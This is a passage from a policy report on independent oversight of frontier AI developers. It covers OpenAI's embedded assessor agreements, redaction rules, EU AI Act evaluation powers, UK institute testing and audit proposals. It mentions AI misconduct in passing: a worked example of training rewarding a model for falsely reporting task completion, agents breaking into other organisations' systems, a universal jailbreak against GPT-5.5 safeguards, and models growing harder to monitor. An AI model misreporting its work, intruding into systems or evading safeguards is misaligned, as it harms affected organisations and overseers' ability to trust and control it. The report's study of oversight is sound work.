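OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" weakens this protection. Many unfavourable findings will rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could want a passage removed because it is embarrassing and truthfully say that it is confidential. The EMA makes the final decision on such requests for drug trials. At OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which 金融界 says can see the full reports. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers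 but belongs to the organisation under assessment.

Apollo's terms allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It could therefore mention a redaction that left a conclusion intact but made that conclusion hard to check. By contrast, METR's four-company report noted only redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

Information from conversations with staff has stricter rules. Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is defensible, since an engineer may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's work, whereas an attestation puts the company on record. But it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that an employee may have offered because managers were ignoring it.

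If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The reason for a refusal may be unclear, since the employee may have been wrong, or the fact may be a trade secret or embarrassing. Apollo could make refusals easier to interpret by reporting the total number of requests, since readers may draw different conclusions from one refusal in 30 than from one in two.

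### How a finding would reach the reader

Suppose Apollo examines 1,000 task attempts from a training run. In 60 of them, the training process rewarded the model for falsely reporting that it had finished. Apollo traces this to a fault in one scoring program. An engineer then mentions that the team had known about the fault for two months. OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the rate and the cause from its report, saying they reveal how OpenAI trains models. It also declines to attest to the engineer's remark.

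| What Apollo learned | Which term applies | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes rewarded false reports | OpenAI cannot have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable | The finding |
| This happened in 60 of 1,000 attempts, because of a fault in a scoring program | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence | A statement that evidence is missing, and how much that matters |
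| The team had known for two months | A staff remark needs attestation or independent proof | A statement that OpenAI declined to attest, and what Apollo therefore cannot conclude |

If Apollo accepted the redactions, the published passage might read:

> Training sometimes rewarded the model for falsely reporting that it had finished a task. At OpenAI's request, we have removed details about how often this happened and why. Readers cannot judge how serious the problem was without them. OpenAI declined to attest to an employee's statement, so we reach no conclusion about when the company learned of the problem.

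Under the 2025 contract terms, OpenAI could have withheld approval of the whole publication. A reader of this passage would at least know that something had gone wrong and that evidence was missing, but not how large the problem was. Apollo estimated the rate at 6% from its sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 7.5%, but the published wording would also be true if the rate were 0.1%. Apollo could propose "between 1% and 10%" instead, which would show the scale while revealing very little about OpenAI's methods.

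The engineer's remark could still reach the public if Apollo found a dated message in which the team discussed the fault. Such a message would probably be on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but none of the four assessors has access to it, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, whom NPR interviewed. Assessors may therefore often be unable to find independent proof of the kind of fact that staff are most likely to mention.

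The report might also appear only after OpenAI had repaired the scoring program. Security researchers accept a similar delay when they find a flaw in software, because early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker for a fault in training that outsiders cannot exploit, and during a long delay people could use the affected model without knowing about the problem.

Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the faulty run had produced such a model, the finding would go to the board's committee but not into the public report, so the public might learn nothing about it. This is a serious gap in a programme concerned with models in training and internal use, because outsiders cannot test these models themselves.

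### Access below employee level

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee could hardly raise a concern in confidence under that rule.

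Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet. It said it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce has some reason to believe this, since it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

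Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he considers the assessors good choices. He also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention 12 September. They may fulfill the accord, but its commitment to work with independent evaluators is easier to meet than a promise of employee-like access.

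In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much access Apollo was getting. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

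If Meinke is right, Apollo could probably test only part of the first claim it was supposed to assess, that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. The other three claims concern the results of evaluations, behaviour during internal use, and whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about such behaviour, and records from one part of training would provide little evidence about them. Nightingale likewise concluded that the access was insufficient for assessing the claims. Chen described the access as "initial", so OpenAI may provide more.

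EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The public knows this before either report exists because Apollo has the right to discuss its working conditions. But Chen's response shows that using this right can strain the relationship that further access depends on.

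### The company's choice of assessors

OpenAI chose all four organisations and can choose others next time. Each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for people who will handle secrets. It would be a problem if OpenAI used it to exclude a critic, and outsiders would struggle to detect this unless Transluce reported the rejection.

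Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, so payment is less of a concern there. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to compensate all its assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the result. An assessor paid on those terms is not rewarded for a particular finding, but may still hope for another contract.

Assessors may also hope to work for the company they assess. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded work included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assessed. The field is small enough for such moves to matter. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI's safety staff.

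### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had accused three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

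Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak said he had tried to follow the company's policies, which were still changing during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

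OpenAI replied the next day that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also sent staff an internal memo. The two accounts conflict, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

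The dismissals could harm later assessments even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an assessor as little as possible. In the earlier example, ten interviews that each had a 20% chance of exposing a problem had a combined chance of 89%. If fear halved the chance for each interview to 10%, the combined chance would fall to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

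The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, and to keep Altman's promise of employee-like access. The November protocols partly meet the first request, because approved employees now know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. The protocols may also discourage other employees from doing so, since they can discuss substantive matters with Apollo only with the company's knowledge.

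### What a credible report should disclose

An announcement that six experts had spent four months inside OpenAI would be evidence that its models are safe only if readers also knew what the experts could examine, what they asked for and did not get, and who could change their text.

Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues proposed a standard format for this information in *Audit Cards* (2025). An audit card would accompany an evaluation and describe who the auditors are, the scope of their work, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. The researchers examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access.

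Apollo and Transluce should be able to fill in most of a card like this. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and its list of refused requests would add information that a description of access alone would miss. The methods section may be the hardest to complete, because a full description of a test can reveal confidential details of the system tested.

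A card would show readers that an assessment was narrow, but would not make it broader. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, therefore recommend that, at a minimum, assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a serious concern. They also want assessments to cover at least how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

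OpenAI's programme covers the first and third areas fairly directly. It does less on permissions, and its assessments are temporary. Transluce can escalate concerns to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's committee. It can also approach the committee directly. None of these people or bodies can publish a finding over the company's objection. A public authority would have to do that, if legislators gave it the power.

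### The five questions applied to OpenAI's agreements

| Question | Contract terms published in 2025 | Embedded assessments from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | OpenAI chose the assessors and offered to pay them; some declined | OpenAI chose them; Transluce accepts no payment |
| Can anyone compel access? | No | No; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| How does the assessor check completeness? | Its own tests, and selected results from OpenAI | Transcripts and internal records within an agreed scope, and for some assessors conversations with approved staff |
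| Can a second party re-run the analysis? | Others can test a model once it is public | Others can test released models, but lack the internal records |
| Who decides what to publish? | OpenAI must approve publications | The assessors write the reports; OpenAI can seek redactions; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |

OpenAI could improve the fourth answer without releasing anything to the public. It has already arranged secure workspace and confidentiality terms for four organisations, but has given each a different task. If it let Apollo and METR separately analyse the same sample of training records, as Yale had two teams do with Medtronic's trial data, readers could see whether both reached the same conclusion.

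## What governments and scientific panels can see

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers of the most capable AI models to hand over test records and give experts it appoints access to those models. METR, Apollo and Transluce needed a company's consent for everything they saw. Most governments also depend on consent, and the scientists who write international reports on AI usually see even less.

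### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, because their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

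The European Commission's basic formal tool is a request for information. Under the current wording of its *Article 91*, it may request the documentation that companies have to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. A company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A company that handed over seven of ten test runs when asked for all ten would break the law, although the AI Office would still have to find out about the other three.

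If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself, or the European Commission can appoint outside experts to do so. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the servers that run the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state. It can ask for all the access that the company's employees have, which OpenAI's November agreements did not provide. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are looking at.

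The Commission chooses the experts, usually through an open call or from a standing list. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all had agreements with AI companies in 2026, so the assessors who know these companies' systems best may look the least independent. The rule does not automatically exclude them. The company under evaluation can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

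### Secrecy, deletion and the company's own experts

The Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" (Article 78, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), and they must delete it once they no longer need it (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*). Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but someone who doubts a finding two years later may then have to go back to the company for the evidence.

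If the Commission moves towards a fine, the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. It can appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to read the Commission's evidence, including other companies' confidential documents that it may not see itself. The regulation excludes some material, such as the Commission's internal papers. These experts cannot be the company's employees, and must tell the Commission if they join the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

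A second team can therefore examine the same confidential evidence as the first, which did not happen with METR's work at Anthropic. But the company hires the second team to defend it, so that team has no reason to point out mistakes in the company's favour.

### What the Commission had done by late 2026

The European Commission calls informal discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

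Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name. The Commission asked how these companies protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

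In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

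By late November, there was no public sign that the Commission had compelled a company to open a model for evaluation. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, organisers and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell urged the Commission to go further. They objected that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results for itself.

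That would take more specialists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a secure whistleblower channel, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking completeness, because an employee may know about the three missing runs.

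### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI was still testing. A legal commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the EU's AI Act may not cover such models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. A company could therefore argue that it has no obligations under the Act for a model it uses only internally.

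The Commission has some basis for a broader reading. Companies must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can happen well before release. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how companies can comply with the Act, treats evaluation as integral to a model's entire lifecycle. These points are weaker for a model the company keeps to itself, perhaps to speed up its own research, than for one it intends to sell. Lawyers still disagree about the Act's reach.

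### The Code of Practice and its exemptions

Companies that sign the Code must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Under the terms summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, they should receive adequate access, for example to the model's internal states, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

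A company may skip the external evaluation if comparison with another model has already shown that its own is similarly safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could become important because there are few evaluators. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with experts from 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback with some concerns. Strict scoring would make evaluations more credible, but it could also make it easier for companies to claim that no suitable evaluator was available.

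Signatories to the Code keep detailed safety records for at least ten years but publish only high-level summaries, and only where needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Government institutes that test by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute has one of the largest government teams for testing AI models. It has no legal power to demand access, but companies let it test some models before release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote in its first year or so, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are worrying, staff spend one or two weeks trying to draw out more of the model's abilities. The most intensive tests, which can take several weeks, use outside specialists and sometimes measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous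 task.

The institute decides which findings to publish, within the limits of its agreements with companies. Its first results, in 2024, referred to four companies' models by colour names, so readers could not tell which was which. Later reports have named models. The institute generally withholds details that would help someone cause harm, and its analyses of how an attacker might use a model often depend on highly sensitive information.

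Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, described in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), shows how useful such access can be and where it can fall short. The institute gave the model individual hacking tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 could complete the simulation, and it was the most capable model the institute had tested on the individual tasks. Specialists also spent six hours attacking OpenAI's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer any prohibited request.

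OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed they worked. The institute could not verify the final version. The public therefore had good evidence that the model could do harm, but only OpenAI's word that the safeguards would prevent it. An assessor needs access after the last fix as well as before it. Transformer also points out that OpenAI did not have to follow the institute's advice.

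The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also relies on voluntary agreements. In 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the British institute, and the two published joint reports. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like METR, CAISI could test the DeepSeek models without the company's permission. A government institute can therefore be freest to publish about foreign models that outsiders can already test themselves.

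Neither institute certifies models as safe. The British one wrote in its early account that the science was too new to support certification. An international network, which now has ten members including the UK, the US, Kenya and the EU, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

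### Scientific reports that rely on published evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 30 countries nominate advisers to it. Its authors use what AI companies publish but have no right to inspect the companies' records. The first full edition, in January 2025, put an asterisk beside each reference that came from an AI company and each preprint with at least half its authors at such companies, so readers could see how much of the evidence for a claim came from the industry.

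Readers cannot tell from an asterisk what companies left out. The 2026 edition lists developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary among the obstacles to managing risk.

The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and synthesise existing research. The resolution that created the panel gives it no power to obtain unpublished results from companies.

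The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has dealt with a similar problem. Its authors may cite sources that the public cannot easily obtain, such as an unpublished technical report, but they must assess the quality themselves and supply a copy that expert reviewers can request. They may not cite scientific results they have only been told about.

If writers of AI assessments adopted the same rule, they could cite METR's redacted evidence on research at Anthropic only if Anthropic let the reviewers read it. They could not cite a researcher's unpublished account of a result at all. The rule would keep much of the most informative evidence out of their reports, but they could include some of it if a few reviewers read it under a confidentiality agreement. Climate researchers need such agreements less because most of their important data are public.

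The EU's scientific panel is in a stronger position than either of the international bodies. If it needs a company's records for its work, it can ask the Commission to request them, though the Commission decides whether to do so.

### Four levels of assurance

When outsiders check a company's claims, readers need to know how thorough the check was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the model is.

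| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can conclude | Possible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits one system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The findings about that system hold if the company's information is accurate | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole | The findings cover company-level risks and depend less on the company's word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
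| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and examines all relevant systems and processes | Very little rests on trust, but serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, with methods that resist deception | The company is not hiding anything that would materially change the conclusion | No |

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall near the first level, because it covered one model and relied on OpenAI's answers. METR's acceleration study at Anthropic came closer to the second, though an auditor at a higher level would also have checked Anthropic's scores.

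A model or its safeguards can change days after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, an assessment of GPT-5.5's safeguards would have lapsed as soon as OpenAI replaced them.

### Licensed verification organisations and who would pay them

Several US laws and bills would give this work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority licenses to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed rules for IVOs.

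An IVO would first record a plan stating its question, the exact version of the system and the evidence it needs, much as a drug company files a protocol before a trial. If the AI company objected to a request for evidence, a neutral arbitrator would decide. If the IVO still could not get the evidence it needed, it could report "insufficient evidence" as its finding, so a company would gain less by withholding bad results.

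The company and the body that licenses the IVO would receive the full report. Regulators and courts would see it if a problem needed correcting, and the public would get a structured statement of the assessment's scope, result and limits. Unlike a redaction summary, this system would let a public authority, or a private body with a similar role, see the withheld evidence and judge whether the company had good reason to withhold it.

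AI companies would pay fees into a fund, but the fund's administrator would choose and pay the IVOs that assess them. The proposal draws on the fees that drug companies pay for FDA reviews and the mandatory company fees that fund the US board overseeing company auditors. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could block.

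Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that assessed their securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. An AI assessor chosen and paid by the company it assesses could face the same pressure. Suppose the assessor earns $2 million a year from the company and expects a critical report to raise the chance of losing that contract from 10% to 50%. Publishing the report would cost it an expected $800,000 in the following year. The company could not impose that cost if a fund assigned the work.

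### State laws and federal bills

Kalkar and colleagues list the relevant American laws and proposals as of October 2026. Only Illinois had made outside audits compulsory.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who must have an assessment? | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Competent, financially independent auditors examine catastrophic risks |
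| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | A state agency designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody | A pilot with up to five IVOs; a company can use its verification as evidence in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful |
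| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | The attorney general would license IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers, twice a year | CAISI would license IVOs and the law would override some state laws |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department would license IVOs |

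The voluntary laws may still have some effect. Connecticut's, for instance, gives companies a reason to seek verification, which could help them in a lawsuit. But a company that expects a bad result can skip verification. If Congress doesn't pass the federal bill before it lapses in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures concentrate on catastrophic risks and the companies that build the models. They want IVOs also to assess how employers, schools and public services use AI, because a model that passes a laboratory test may still harm job applicants. They also mention a draft bill from Anthropic that suggests government action only where an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, defined in terms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even under excellent terms, an assessor could find a serious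 problem that fell below such a threshold.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give assessors time to finish a study while its findings still mattered.

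### The case against a permanent system

A shortage of specialists may limit independent assessment more than cost, which is a common objection. METR's acceleration study took about 28 weeks of one person's time and covered one question at one company. Two such studies a year at each of five companies would take 280 weeks of work, or about six full-time people. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four broad kinds of risk, which would raise the figure to about 24 people if each kind needed the same effort. The leading companies could easily afford to pay that many people, but they compete with assessors for the few who are qualified.

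The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, because regulators, contractors and arbitrators might all hold copies of a company's records. Anthropic could object to the UK parliamentary committee's request for METR's unredacted report for the same reason. Assessors could instead read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as OpenAI's assessors do. The EU's power to switch off logging would give the Commission's experts some privacy there.

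Companies may also capture the system by influencing the rules and the assessors until the assessments protect them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large companies could absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals. Exempting smaller developers would help, and the FRONTIER AI Act would apply only to very large ones. Supporters of auditing have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could receive more work under such a system, though this does not make the paper's arguments wrong.

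Reliance on a few assessors might be the most serious problem, because it would persist even if all of them were honest. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that evaluators and company staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. If every assessor uses similar tests, a second assessment may only repeat the first one's mistake. Anthropic has started an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, which adds another assessor, but with Anthropic's support.

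Testing work is concentrated in some government institutes too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied three joint tests by the international network of institutes. In each, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but in these exercises it ran tests that others had designed and was not yet setting the scientific questions.

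### The five questions applied to the EU system

| Question | Evaluations by the Commission | External evaluations under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | The Commission chooses the experts; public money pays for them | The company chooses; the AI Office plans to score evaluators' financial independence |
| Can anyone compel access? | Yes, with fines for refusal | The evaluator cannot, though the AI Office can question the company about the access it gave |
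| How does the assessor check completeness? | Fines for incomplete answers, its own tests, and a whistleblower channel | Whatever records and tests the company's agreement allows |
| Can a second party re-run the analysis? | The Commission can appoint other experts, and a company facing a fine can have its own examine the evidence | Only if the company admits another evaluator |
| Who decides what to publish? | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | Mostly the company, which may publish only a summary |

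Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 obliges the Commission to publish what it learns. The FDA posts its reviews of approved drugs, and the Fed publishes a result for every bank it tests. The Commission, however, could evaluate an AI model and leave the public with little more than the company's own account.

The rules for outside evaluators may become clearer in 2027. On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals for a January workshop on embedded assessments. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop asks what evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if the missing material affects its conclusions. METR's contract with Anthropic already gives METR the right to say this. If the AI Office made that right a condition of an adequate evaluation under the Code, assessors would no longer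 have to negotiate it with each company.

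## Checking calculations on data that cannot be released

Readers of a redaction summary know that evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the calculations behind a conclusion. Economists have the same difficulty with tax, income and health records, which many governments open only to accredited researchers on secure computers. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a trusted third party re-run such studies and certify that the results reproduce. A French agency already does this. AI evaluation data would need further safeguards, because the assessor often has secrets too and the company supplying the files has a stake in the result.

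### How cascad re-runs a study

The Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data (cascad) is a nonprofit co-founded in 2019 by Christophe Pérignon, a finance professor. For studies that use confidential government data, it works with CASD, the French centre that hosts the data on secure machines. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes the certification steps.

1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code with explanatory comments, and a file listing the datasets, the software and the version of every library.
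2. CASD sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that contains the confidential data and the code.
3. A cascad reviewer runs the code and compares its output with the tables and figures in the paper. The French committee on statistical secrecy has to accredit this reviewer, as it does researchers.
4. CASD ends the reviewer's access when the certification is finished, which should take no more than four weeks.
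5. The researcher receives a certificate, and the code and paper normally go into a public archive.

The certification costs €500. The secure environment costs another €2,000, though CASD pays for a project's first one. CASD says cascad has completed more than 30 of these certifications, and that the reviewer always works in a different environment from the researcher's. This matters because code often depends on a file or setting that exists only on its author's machine.

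Results can leave the secure system only if they follow secrecy rules. Under the French rules for business statistics, each figure in a table must cover at least three firms, and no firm may account for more than 85% of it. If a sales total covered only two firms, each could subtract its own sales and learn the other's. A certifier needs to take out less than a researcher, because the comparison happens inside the system and only the verdict has to leave.

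The Bank of Portugal's research laboratory does not let researchers see the real records. *Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) explains that they write their code on the bank's servers using deliberately altered data. The output from the altered data can't be used, but once the code works, the laboratory's staff run it on the originals. An AI company could similarly give an assessor dummy transcripts and then run the finished code on the real ones. But the assessor would have to trust the company's staff to run the right code on the right files, and the company, unlike the Bank of Portugal, would care about the result.

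### How often results reproduce

Re-running a study's code often fails to reproduce the original results. In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon and another group of colleagues checked more than 1,000 results from 168 research teams, who had all answered the same six questions with the same trading data. The teams' code gave exactly the same results only 52% of the time. The teams had also overestimated how reproducible their own work would be.

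Andrew Chang and Phillip Li, two economists at US government agencies, had earlier tried to reproduce the main finding of 67 papers from 13 economics journals. They succeeded for 22 papers (33%) without contacting the authors. With the authors' help, and excluding papers that used confidential data or software they did not have, they succeeded for 29 of 59 (49%).

More articles reproduce when researchers know in advance that someone may check. The journal *Management Science* began requiring data and code in 2019, and more than 700 volunteers later tested nearly 500 of its articles. When the volunteers could obtain the data and software, over 95% of the articles under the new rule reproduced fully or largely. Before the rule, only 12% of authors had supplied their materials, and 55% of those articles reproduced. Those authors had shared their materials by choice, so they were probably more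 careful than most, and the rule's effect may be larger than the difference between the two rates.

But the volunteers could not obtain all the data for 29% of the articles under the new rule, and the success rate falls to 68% if those articles count as failures. Much of this gap is due to confidential data, and a service like cascad can reduce it.

Most failures to reproduce results come from lost files, changed software or poor records, and few suggest fraud. AI companies' staff work under more time pressure than academics and rarely expect an outsider to run their scoring code, so there is little reason to think their results would reproduce more often than academic ones.

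### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate means that the stated code, applied to the stated data, produces the published tables. If the data are wrong, rerunning the code will produce the same wrong tables. For example, a cascad reviewer would have certified a correct calculation on the Facebook dataset that was missing half its US users.

The method can also be unsound. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated ideas, all false, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researcher publishes only that one, rerunning the code will reproduce the published result exactly, even though the idea is false.

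Some conclusions come from judgement rather than code. A certifier with access to METR's redacted evidence on Anthropic could have confirmed that the index rose 1.9 times as fast. But METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration was a judgement, so a certifier could only have read the same evidence and agreed or disagreed.

The researcher chooses cascad and pays its fee. This arrangement would be worrying for an assessor of AI risk, but it matters less for a certifier, who has very little room for leniency. The certifier checks whether the numbers match, and an accredited colleague could repeat the check.

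### When the assessor has secrets too

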